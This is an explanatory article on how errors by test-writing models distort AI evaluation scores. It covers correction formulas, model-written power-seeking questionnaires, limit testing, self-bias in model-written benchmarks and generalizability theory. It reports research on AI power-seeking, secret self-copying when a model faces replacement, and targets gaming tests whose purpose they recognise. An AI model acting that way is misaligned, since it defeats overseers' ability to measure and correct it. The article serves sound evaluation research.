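# Separating the test-writing model's errors from the tested model's properties in AI evaluations

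## How a test written by one model can misreport another

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system knows, what it can do or how it tends to behave. In many evaluations, a second language model, the *generator*, writes the questions, scenarios, attacks or user messages for the model under study, the *target*. A *judge*, which is often a third model but can be a person, scores what the target did. A single model sometimes fills two of these roles. Evaluators use this setup in questionnaires about a model's attitudes, attempts to explain a model's internal workings, red-teaming (deliberate attacks meant to provoke harmful output), alignment audits and benchmarks for AI agents. In all of these, the result depends on the generator as well as the target.

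Suppose a generator writes the question "How many prime numbers lie between 10 and 20?" and records 3 as the correct answer. There are four: 11, 13, 17 and 19. The target answers 4, the judge compares this with the answer key, and the target loses a mark for a correct answer. A target that made the same mistake as the generator would have gained the mark. In the final score, the target's lost mark is indistinguishable from one lost through ignorance. The question is an *invalid item* because it does not test what it is supposed to test, whatever the target answers.

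Human examiners make the same kind of mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reports that the answer key to an existing high-school exam was wrong on two of its 25 multiple-choice questions. One of the wrong answers listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. At most one model had matched the key on either question, so nearly all the models had lost both marks.

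### Why evaluators use generators

Building tests by hand takes a lot of researcher time. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of the same name from the AI company Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour, and a model then writes scenarios, plays the user and scores the conversations. They used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. The test suites took a few days to design and generate.

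Human testers also cannot cover everything a user might type, and most organisations lack the expertise and staff to test rigorously. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, add that inventing and reading harmful material can distress testers. In their experiment, 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised the average success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. A reader who saw those figures without knowing who had written the attacks might conclude that the assistants had become much less safe. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted the auditing agents themselves to be evaluated.

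A generator can also adjust a test as it runs, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released for wider use, has one model converse with the target over many turns, invent tools and their outputs, and change course according to what the target does. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concedes that relying on current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits how effective the tests can be.

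### How invalid items change the score

Count an item as a failure when the evaluation reports a fault on it, such as a wrong answer or a lie. Let $e$ be the share of items that are invalid, $p$ the target's failure rate on valid items and $q$ its failure rate on invalid ones. The evaluator wants to know $p$, but observes

$$r = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

A fraction $e$ of the test items are invalid. Valid items produce failures at rate $p$, and invalid items at rate $q$.

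Suppose a test for dishonesty has 1,000 scenarios, with $e = 0.10$, $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.60$. In the 100 invalid scenarios, the user asks for a piece of fiction, and the judge counts any invented story as a lie. The target fails 45 of the 900 valid scenarios and 60 of the 100 invalid ones, so the observed failure rate is 10.5%. The 60 failures in invalid scenarios are *false alarms*, or results that indicate a fault the target does not have, and they account for 6 of the 10.5 percentage points.

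Suppose a second target takes the same test. It is just as honest as the first but usually asks what the story is for before writing anything. Its $p$ is still 0.05, but its $q$ is 0.20, so it scores 4.5% + 2% = 6.5%. On a leaderboard, the first target looks about 60% more dishonest than the second, even though both lie in exactly 5% of the scenarios that test for lying. Giving every target identical questions therefore does not make the comparison fair, because targets can differ in how they respond to a broken question.

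Invalid items can also hide a fault. Suppose the generator omits any occasion to lie from half the scenarios. Then $e = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, and the formula reduces to $r = p/2$. A target that lies in 20% of the valid scenarios gets a reported rate of 10%. This is *false reassurance*, a result that misses a fault the target has.

A little rearranging covers both directions:

$$r - p = e\,(q - p)$$

The distortion is the share of invalid items times the difference between the target's rate of the behaviour on invalid items, $q$, and its rate on valid ones, $p$. The target looks worse than it is if $q$ is larger than $p$, and better if $q$ is smaller. If the two are equal, the overall rate is correct even though many of the individual results are meaningless.

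An $e$ of 0.10 is realistic. For *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of programming problems built by a model-driven process, three experts checked 300 random problems and found 89.1% of them valid. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that a similar check of 150 model-written coding tasks found wrong reference solutions in 12.7% of them, though these tasks served as training data rather than as a test.

The rate also varies with the generator. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Their filters rejected 3.5% of the items from GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those from Qwen3-Next. These percentages measure $e$ only roughly, because some items failed for reasons of format and a model did part of the filtering. Two people checked a sample of 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal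 flaw in 5 (3.4%). Zheng and colleagues also suspect that many question sets look hard because they are faulty. Generators with more rejected items wrote questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well, but the correlation of about −0.62 is weak evidence because it comes from only six generators.

Even a small $e$ matters when the targets are good. On a question with a wrong key, $q$ is close to 1 for a target that knows the subject, while a target that doesn't sometimes matches the wrong key by luck. When every leading model answers nearly all the valid questions correctly, $p$ is close to zero for each, and the term $eq$ determines their order. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematical word problems, about 5% of which are invalid. Before these were corrected, DeepSeek-R1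 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared, and afterwards it ranked second from the top.

### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r - e\,q}{1 - e}$$

For the first target above, this is (0.105 − 0.06) / 0.90 = 0.05, the true rate. Evaluators can estimate $e$ and $q$ by having people judge whether each item in a random sample is valid, without seeing how the target responded. The share they reject estimates $e$, and the target's failure rate on the rejected items estimates $q$. If they reject 20 of 200 items, and the target failed 12 of those 20, the estimates are $e = 0.10$ and $q = 0.60$.

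With a sample of that size, the corrected 5% has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 1.5% to 8.5%, even if $r$ is exact. The evaluators could instead drop the 20 invalid scenarios and count failures among the 180 valid ones, which gives a slightly narrower interval in this example. The formula is worth using when failures on invalid scenarios are rarer than real failures, because it uses the results of the whole test, while the simple count uses only the checked sample.

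The sample has to be random, which rules out some good ways of finding bad items. Truong and colleagues flag questions on which the pattern of right and wrong answers fits poorly with the rest of the test, such as a question that strong models miss and weak models get right. On some benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. This method is useful for repairing a test, but a flagged sample can't be used to estimate $e$ directly, because its items are flawed far more often than average.

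The correction also assumes that people can recognise an invalid item. The two checkers in *BenchBench* gave the same verdict on fatal flaws for 97.3% of the items, but flaws were so rare that most of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Checkers can also be influenced by what they are shown. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether models recommend products that do not exist, showed people the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards that verdict.

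When every target gets the same questions, one round of checking gives $e$ for all of them, though evaluators still have to work out $q$ for each. When the generator adapts its questions to the target, each target gets different items, and evaluators need a fresh sample to estimate both numbers. The correction recovers the failure rate only on the valid items in the test, so if the target tells lies only in situations that the generator did not write, that rate will be low and falsely reassuring.

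Finally, the formula takes the judge's scores as correct. If they are not, similar algebra applies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct responses, $s$ the share of correct responses that the judge accepts and $c$ the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. The share that the judge accepts overall, $a$, and the solution for $\theta$ are

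$$a = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{a + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. A target that is right half the time then scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the scores of targets whose true accuracy is below 75% and lower the scores of those above it.

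To estimate $s$ and $c$, people have to label a sample of responses, and a small sample can make the corrected rate badly wrong. For the film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In the same study, the judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled and moved the reported rate by only 4 points. An evaluator who saw only that rate would have thought the judge much more accurate than it was.

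*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that evaluators can reuse a judge's error rates on another target only if the judge errs equally often on both, which may be true of similar targets. There is less reason to expect $q$ to be the same across targets, because it describes the target's own behaviour.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have long separated two qualities of a test. *Reliability* is how consistent its results are when it is repeated, and *validity* is whether it measures what it claims to measure. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of the American testing profession's standards, describes checking reliability by comparing each person's scores each time they take the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced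 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), asks evaluators to consider validity before they choose a test, to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to compare automated scoring with human judgement on a representative sample.

A test generator that makes the same mistake every time gives reliable but invalid scores. If it always leaves out the last prime when it counts primes, the answer keys in every new batch of questions will be wrong in the same way, and a good target model will get the same poor score on every run. The close agreement between runs will then look like evidence that the test is sound. Real generators come close to this. In the *X-Coder* check, 94% of the wrong test labels came from one type of task, for which the process produced tests with empty expected outputs.

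More data does not reduce this kind of error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by a question itself, such as confusing wording, from errors caused by temporary circumstances, such as a tired test-taker. Repetition averages out the temporary errors, but not those that recur each time the question is asked. In the dishonesty example, 100,000 scenarios from the same generator would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10.3% to 10.7%, far above the true rate of 5%.

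Gupta and colleagues tested the consistency and accuracy of judges separately. For consistency, they had models score each of 50 conversations five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. For accuracy, they compared the models' scores with human labels on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86. To test the generator, they varied the model that played the user while the targets were instructed to show a particular quirk, such as a tone that grows peppier during the conversation. With GPT-5 as the user, the peppy target scored only about 1 point above an ordinary one on a 10-point scale, against about 6 points with the other models. They ran each experiment three times. Repeating the GPT-5 runs did not bring out the quirk, but changing the generator did.

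## Model-written questions about power-seeking

In December 2022, Anthropic released 154 sets of questions that a language model had written to test how language models behave. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were made. Sixteen of the sets cover risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power, wealth or survival. For these, crowdworkers (people paid for short tasks) wrote a second version on the same subjects, so the same model can be tested on both. When two researchers did this in 2024, a model looked strongly power-seeking on one version but not on the other.

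### How Perez and colleagues made the questions

Of the 154 sets, 133 consist of statements that a target accepts or rejects. The generator was an Anthropic chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards replies that people prefer. Its prompt described a person with a given trait and asked for statements that this person, but not others, would agree with. Perez and colleagues sampled 5,000 such statements for each trait, and 5,000 that the person would disagree with. A preference model, which predicts the reply a person would prefer, then estimated whether each statement had the right label. The researchers kept up to 500 statements of each kind, choosing those with the most certain labels.

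The advanced-risk questions are longer and offer two answers. One asks whether the target would want to become President of the United States, and "yes" counts as a desire for power. The researchers wrote ten examples for each behaviour and showed the generator five at a time. From 60,000 candidates they kept the 500 that the preference model rated best for relevance and correct labelling. They did this once with (A) as the answer that shows the behaviour and once with (B).

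Three crowdworkers checked each of at least 100 questions per set. For the 133 sets of statements, the majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels. For the advanced-risk sets, the crowdworkers' answers matched the label on 93% of the model-written questions and 97% of the human-written ones. They rated the model-written questions 4.13 out of 5 for relevance and the human-written ones 4.39. These comparisons leave out the sets in which the human-written questions had more than two possible answers, and the published charts have no results for power, wealth or survival. The 93% and 97% are therefore not direct evidence about the power-seeking questions.

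Checking labels can also let an invalid item through. Perez and colleagues asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, and the generator produced "I support slavery". The label is correct, but almost everyone else would reject the statement too, so a target gains a point for agreeing with Parfit just by rejecting slavery.

The tested models were Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest ones' answers matched the user's stated view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and language research. More RLHF made models more likely to choose answers expressing a desire for power or survival. Perez and colleagues called these desires "stated" throughout, and warned that a model may produce "I desire wealth" only because such sentences are common in its training text. These findings are about models from 2022,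 but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses several of the statement sets, including one about discomfort with having power.

Perez and colleagues compared a target's results on model-written and human-written material for one subject, gender bias. They had the generator write 3,000 sentences in the style of Winogender, a gender-bias test with 60 hand-made examples. In the test, a model fills in the pronoun for a person with a given occupation. For nearly every model, the measured bias on the new sentences fell within the confidence interval from the originals. But writers have little room to differ on Winogender sentences, which all follow the same narrow pattern, and much more on questions about power, which can be about almost anything.

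### The 2024 re-examination

In a summer research project, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, Dev and Hobbhahn (2024) gave both versions of the advanced-risk questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The collection has about 24,500 questions in 16 categories, and people wrote roughly a third of them. The tested model answers each question with only a single letter.

Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, which was the largest gap. Across the 16 categories, the average difference between the two versions was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The differences were statistically significant in 14 categories (15 by the count in the appendix). The significance test compared four runs of the same questions, so it rules out only chance variation in the target's answers.

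### Which version is right

The gap alone is not enough to answer this. Invalid items can raise or lower either rate, as the formula in the previous section describes, and the two versions also put the target in different situations. A model might turn down the presidency but accept a seat on an editorial committee, in which case 25% and 88% could both be accurate, each for its own mix of questions. Both rates could also be wrong.

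Ordinary labelling mistakes are too rare to explain much of the 63-point gap between the two versions. Each wrong label changes how one question counts, so if 7% of the labels in one version and 3% in the other are wrong, those mistakes can account for at most 10 points.

An inverted answer key could explain far more of the gap. Dev and Hobbhahn report that some categories had their entire answer keys inverted, naming power-seeking and wealth-seeking. An inverted key turns a rate of $r$ into $1 - r$. If the key for the human-written power-seeking questions was inverted, Haiku's 25% should have been 75%, and Haiku favored the power-seeking answer in both versions. If the key for the model-written questions was inverted, the 88% should have been 12%, and Haiku favored the power-seeking answer in neither. Either correction shrinks the gap from 63 points to 13. Dev and Hobbhahn do not say which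 version had the inverted key, or whether they corrected it before calculating the rates, so the 63-point gap is weak evidence about how people and models write questions. Haiku's average gap of 23 points is less affected, because 50-point errors in two categories would account for only about 6 of those points.

The two sets of questions also differ in format. Every model-written question has two possible answers, while some human-written ones have up to eight. If only one answer counts as a match, a tested model that picks at random will match half the time with two answers and a quarter of the time with four. The human-written questions also end with "Answer:", while the model-written ones never do, and small differences like this can alter a model's replies.

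Many of the model-written items were faulty. Some had answers but no question. Others contained stray tags or several questions, and some identical questions appeared more than ten times. In rare cases, the text revealed the purpose of the test. For example, one answer ended with "(Hint: the system is seeking power/influence)". Dev and Hobbhahn think the generator was repeating patterns from its training data and see no sign of intentional deception.

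The human-written questions also had problems. *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking?* (Dev, 2024), an earlier version of the work from July 2024, treated them as the "gold standard". By October, Dev and Hobbhahn had dropped this assumption, partly because of how GPT-4o mini graded the questions on a scale from 1 to 10. They chose a judge from a different model family than the generator so that it would not favour its own writing. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The examples that Perez and colleagues had written for the generator scored 7.5, also lower than the model-written questions.

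The scores may partly reflect style. The grading instructions give a 7 to a sound question that asks directly what the target wants, and an 8 to one that places it in a realistic situation. Crowdworkers had told Perez and colleagues that the generator "likes to build things up", while people got to the point. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that superficial features of a text influence the verdicts of models that judge safety. Unlike the scores, the crowdworkers' ratings slightly favored the human-written questions for relevance on the sets they compared. An exception was a set about whether a model knows it can solve complex text tasks, where they rated the model-written questions nearly twice as relevant, which shows that people misread instructions too.

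The two versions also covered different topics. Dev and Hobbhahn converted each question to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that a simple classifier could tell the human-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. They found it hard to tell random samples apart by reading them. They are not confident in the measure, and the classifier may have relied partly on formatting.

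Regenerating the questions gives the best clue to the cause. Dev and Hobbhahn wrote new ones with a much more capable model, and the average gap fell to 2–3 points, but only after they had extracted the topics of the human-written questions, such as the appeal of power or the US presidency, and told the generator to write about them. The classifier's accuracy then dropped to 70%. This suggests that a good generator and human writers can get nearly the same result from a target when they ask about the same topics. But the generator and the topics changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the original gap came from bad writing and how much from different subject matter. To separate the two, evaluators could give the same targets four sets of questions, written by the old and new generators with and without the list of topics.

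A small gap would still not prove that the questions are valid, because a generator that closely imitates the human-written questions will also reproduce their omissions. Dev and Hobbhahn left the topic list out of their final sets for this reason, hoping for more variety. One of their two measures of variety rose by only 2.9% on average, and the other fell by 1%.

### Limit testing

Dev and Hobbhahn also propose *limit testing*, which checks questions without a second version for comparison. The evaluator gives a model the definition of power-seeking and tells it to choose the most power-seeking answer to each question, then the least power-seeking in a second run. If the questions are clear and the answer key is correct, the model's answers should match the key 100% of the time in the first run and 0% in the second.

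Suppose a set has 100 questions, and the model matches the key on 92 of them in the first run and 6 in the second. Its range is 86 points. The 8 questions it missed in the first run and the 6 it matched in the second need a closer look, which makes 8 to 14 questions depending on overlap. An inverted key would give close to 0% in the first run and 100% in the second, so the evaluator has to check which run scored higher as well as the size of the range.

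When GPT-4o mini was tested, many of the questions that failed were ones Dev and Hobbhahn also found confusing or mislabelled. Some described something so unethical that the model refused to answer. Dev and Hobbhahn's new questions had a wider range than the originals in most categories. The self-awareness questions did badly because many of the wrong answers were claims to be human, such as "I love eating spicy food!", which the model would not choose even when told to.

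The model that takes the limit test can also cause a narrow range. A weak model may not understand power-seeking well enough to pick the right answer, and Claude models refused more often than others. When Dev and Hobbhahn used software to optimise the instructions but kept the questions the same, the limit moved by up to 35 points on some sets. Running the test with several models would help, since a question that all of them fail is more likely to be flawed.

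Some faulty questions pass a limit test easily. A question with an answer labelled "(Hint: the system is seeking power/influence)" would get a perfect result, because the model can tell from the hint which answer to choose. The test also can't show whether a question set covers the right situations, or whether a target's ordinary answers predict what it would do. The questions with the most obvious purpose do best, and a target that recognises the purpose can give the answer it expects evaluators to want. *When can we trust model evaluations?* uses the work of Perez and colleagues as an example of a test that is trustworthy only if the target is not gaming it.

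### Whether better models write better questions

The newer generator's success fits a result from a different kind of test. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) studied COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. Each question describes an event, such as a girl receiving a trophy, and asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or result. They measured how well 11 open models answered the original questions, then had each model write about 1,000 new ones. An expert and two other people checked 300 questions from each model, and a question counted as valid if all three agreed with the answer given by the model that wrote it.

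Models that answered COPA questions more accurately also tended to write a larger share of valid questions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One of COPA's authors then picked out the valid questions that were good enough to add to the test, and the correlation between accuracy and the share picked was 0.76. The sample is only 11 models from six families, and there were exceptions. For example, Mistral-7B answered 94% of COPA questions correctly and Falcon-40B only 84%, but Falcon-40B wrote a slightly larger share of valid questions (34% against 31%).

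The best writer, Llama 2 70B, scored almost 98% on the original test, but only 46% of the questions it wrote were valid. About 62% of the valid questions were of high quality, or 29% of everything it wrote. Common faults included two answers that meant the same thing or were equally plausible. A writer has to come up with a wrong answer that is related to the event but isn't a likely cause or result of it, which a test-taker never has to do. The models were weak by current standards, so the correlation is more likely to hold today than the 46% figure.

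Gaps in the generator's knowledge affect questions about power-seeking less directly, because whether a target wants power is not a question with a correct answer that the generator could know. For this reason, Perez and colleagues expected their method to suit such questions better than tests of knowledge. Their data offer some support. Among the advanced-risk sets they compared, the model-written labels were clearly worse than the human-written ones only for questions about the target's own architecture, which the generator did not have all the facts about.

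### Audits since 2025

Recent audits have found errors in many benchmarks, though the main statistical method for finding them suits questions with correct answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Like Truong and colleagues, they flagged questions that stronger models are more likely to get wrong than weaker models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, according to a reference that GPT-5.4 compiled from the verdicts of several strong models. Many errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others carried over from an older benchmark into newer ones.

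This method could mislead an evaluator on power-seeking. If stronger models choose the power-seeking answer less often, the answer key may be wrong, or developers may have trained those models better. The method also does not cover the choice of topics, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the 2024 comparison. Truong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own statistical approach and suggest also having experts or models review the content.

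*Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, also audits what the labels in existing benchmarks record. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games used to measure power-seeking, the label records whether the tested model chose the option with more annotated consequences. In one pair, the label flags "I'm ready." but not a question about how to sabotage something. The label in a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, actually recorded whether the answer was correct. In AbstentionBench, the label depends on the judge. On questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-4o's labels matched the original judge's only half the time.

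Even a flawless set of questions might not predict what a model does when it can act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two ways for a model to learn that its developer will replace it. In a questionnaire, the model is told this outright and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work might find the same information in one email among others about lunch plans, fire safety and office gossip, with no list of answers to choose from. They argue that evaluators have not justified inferring how agents will behave from questionnaire answers, and they call their evidence preliminary.

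*SysAdmin* (2026) measures power-seeking directly, from the commands that AI agents run. Five language-model judges read the full log of each session, and each looks for one kind of behaviour, such as acquiring resources or concealing actions. This removes the need for a questionnaire but makes the result depend more on the judges, which were too strict and flagged excessive but harmless actions as power-seeking. The researchers corrected the rates for these errors using the method of Lee and colleagues.

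## Benchmarks on which the model that wrote them ranks first

The model that writes a benchmark can also be one of the models tested on it, as when a developer uses its own model to build a benchmark and then compares that model with its rivals. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, three leading models of the time. Each model wrote a translation test, graded all the translations on it, and took all three tests. On average, each model came first on the test it had written.

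### Three models' translation tests

Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages for which training data is fairly scarce: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English. The model that wrote a text graded its translations from 1 to 6, and Xu and colleagues converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks across the four languages:

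| Target | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

(The ranks in each column average less than 2, apparently because tied translations share the better rank.) A company that relied on any one of these tests would have chosen the model that wrote it.

Xu and colleagues define *self-bias* as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55, so its own test placed it about half a rank higher than the others did. The figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are −0.29 and −0.26. Gemini's Kurdish test, however, did not favour Gemini. The definition treats the other models' tests as accurate, so a model would also appear to have self-bias if those tests ranked it too low.

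A model could gain from writing the test, grading it, or both. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of writing alone by replacing the graders with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models. They measured the effect of grading alone by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Self-bias | Writing only | Grading only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
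| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from grading it compound. All three models showed more self-bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed the most when they only graded. The grading-only experiment used different texts, so the writing-only and grading-only figures do not add up to the figures for doing both. Only Claude's figures clearly fit that conclusion.

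### Uniform style and more varied texts

Xu and colleagues think a model benefits from writing the test because it writes in a narrow style that it also translates easily. They told the models to vary topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled one another, even when the topics differed. They measured similarity by comparing short sequences of characters. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against one another and about 32 against the other two models' texts.

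In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation drops the repetition. Such omissions gave Gemini only a small advantage, since it kept the repetition in 90% of its translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94% for the other two models.

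When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, their texts were about equally varied and self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. A second experiment, with open-ended questions for chatbots, fits the explanation less well. Gemini's self-bias was close to zero in English and −0.39 in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both, so poor command of a language does not explain GPT-4.1's result.

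To test whether more varied texts reduce self-bias, Xu and colleagues took each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba and compared the 50 most similar to the model's other texts (the uniform set) with the 50 least similar (the varied set). With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias was smaller on the varied set for all three models, going from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. When the models graded their own tests, Claude's self-bias only went from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. More varied texts can reduce the advantage a model gets from writing the test, but evaluators also need a grader other than that model.

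### The crossed design

Xu and colleagues paired every generator with every target, which makes their study a *crossed design*. The comparison of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on two versions of the power-seeking questions was crossed too, with two sources of questions and two targets. An example with invented scores, in percent correct, shows what the design can separate:

| Test written by | Target A | Target B | Target C | Test average |
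|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 77 | 73 | 80 |
| B | 71 | 76 | 63 | 70 |
| C | 61 | 57 | 62 | 60 |
| **Target average** | 74 | 70 | 66 | 70 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

$$X_{gt} = \mu + \alpha_g + \beta_t + \gamma_{gt}$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 70. The *generator effect* $\alpha_g$ is how much easier or harder a generator's test is than average (+10 for A's test, 0 for B's and −10 for C's). The *target effect* $\beta_t$ is a target's ability relative to the others (+4 for A, 0 for B and −4 for C). The *interaction* $\gamma_{gt}$ is whatever remains, such as a target doing unusually well on one generator's test.

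Target C's own test is 10 points harder than average and C is 4 points weaker than average, so its expected score on that test is 70 − 10 − 4 = 56. C actually scores 62, an interaction of +6. The same calculation gives +6 for each target on its own test and −3 on the other tests. Every target ranks first on its own test, even though A is the strongest overall.

An evaluator who has only C's test sees scores of 61 for A, 57 for B and 62 for C. The low average could mean that the test is hard or that the targets are weak. C's narrow lead could come from its ability or from having written the test. A thousand more questions from C would make the scores more precise but wouldn't show which explanations are right.

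Leaving out each target's score on its own test makes the ranking worse in this example. A's average falls to 66, B's falls to 67 and C's rises to 68, which reverses the true order, because A has lost its easiest test and C its hardest. A better method is to compare two targets only on tests that neither of them wrote. The gaps then equal the true differences in ability, with A beating B by 4 points on C's test, B beating C by 4 on A's test, and A beating C by 8 on B's test.

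The same method works on the ranks from Xu and colleagues. Gemini is 0.05 ahead of GPT-4.1 on Claude's test, GPT-4.1 is 0.04 ahead of Claude on Gemini's test, and Gemini is 0.27 ahead of Claude on GPT-4.1's test. All three comparisons fit the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude. But the first two gaps add up to only 0.09, so GPT-4.1's test either ranks Claude unusually low or includes some chance variation.

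Generator effects also distort the self-bias figures. The three models' average rank is 1.36 on Claude's test, 1.44 on Gemini's and 1.50 on GPT-4.1's, so part of Claude's good rank on its own test comes from the test rather than from Claude as a translator. Subtracting each test's average before comparing ranks changes Claude's self-bias from −0.55 to −0.44 and GPT-4.1's from −0.29 to −0.40, which brings the two much closer together.

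With only one score for each pairing of generator and tested model, evaluators can't distinguish an interaction from chance. They can do so by having each generator write several separate batches of questions. If model C does unusually well on every batch it wrote, luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Generalizability theory

Exams for people raise the same problem, since a student may do unusually well on one essay topic or with one examiner. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Researchers first estimate how much each source contributes, then use those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be (Rast and Clayson, 2026, *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*). Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses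 "universe" for the conditions of measurement, such as essay prompts and raters, and "population" for the people tested. In an AI evaluation, the tested models are the population, and the models an evaluator might have used to write the test are part of the universe.

Suppose $n_g$ generators each write $n_q$ questions and every target answers all of them. The reliability of the differences between targets is then

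$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_t}{\sigma^2_t + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tg}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_g n_q}}$$

where $\sigma^2_t$ is the variance in the targets' ability, $\sigma^2_{tg}$ the variance of the interaction between targets and generators, and $\sigma^2_e$ the remaining variance between questions and runs. The result lies between 0 and 1. The generator effect does not appear, because a hard test lowers every target's score equally. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a target gets 70% of such questions right.

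Adding questions shrinks only the last term. With one generator, reliability therefore can't exceed $\sigma^2_t/(\sigma^2_t+\sigma^2_{tg})$, however many questions there are. If the two variances are equal, this limit is 0.5. Using four generators raises it to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Researchers who use only one generator can't calculate the limit because they can't estimate $\sigma^2_{tg}$.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the corresponding limit for judges, using about 350,000 scores. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60 when the universe was a panel of nine judges, or 0.80 when it was only the six current ones. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges on 30. The limit nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them separately, though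 they then favoured whichever answer came first. These figures are for judges, and the interaction with generators could be larger or smaller. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variance before deciding what to add more of.

### Self-bias when the test has an answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied self-bias in tests with right and wrong answers. They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, which removes most of the generator effect. Self-bias is the difference between this relative score on the model's own test and on a human-made benchmark for the same task:

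$$B(M) = R(M \mid \text{own test}) - R(M \mid \text{human-made test})$$

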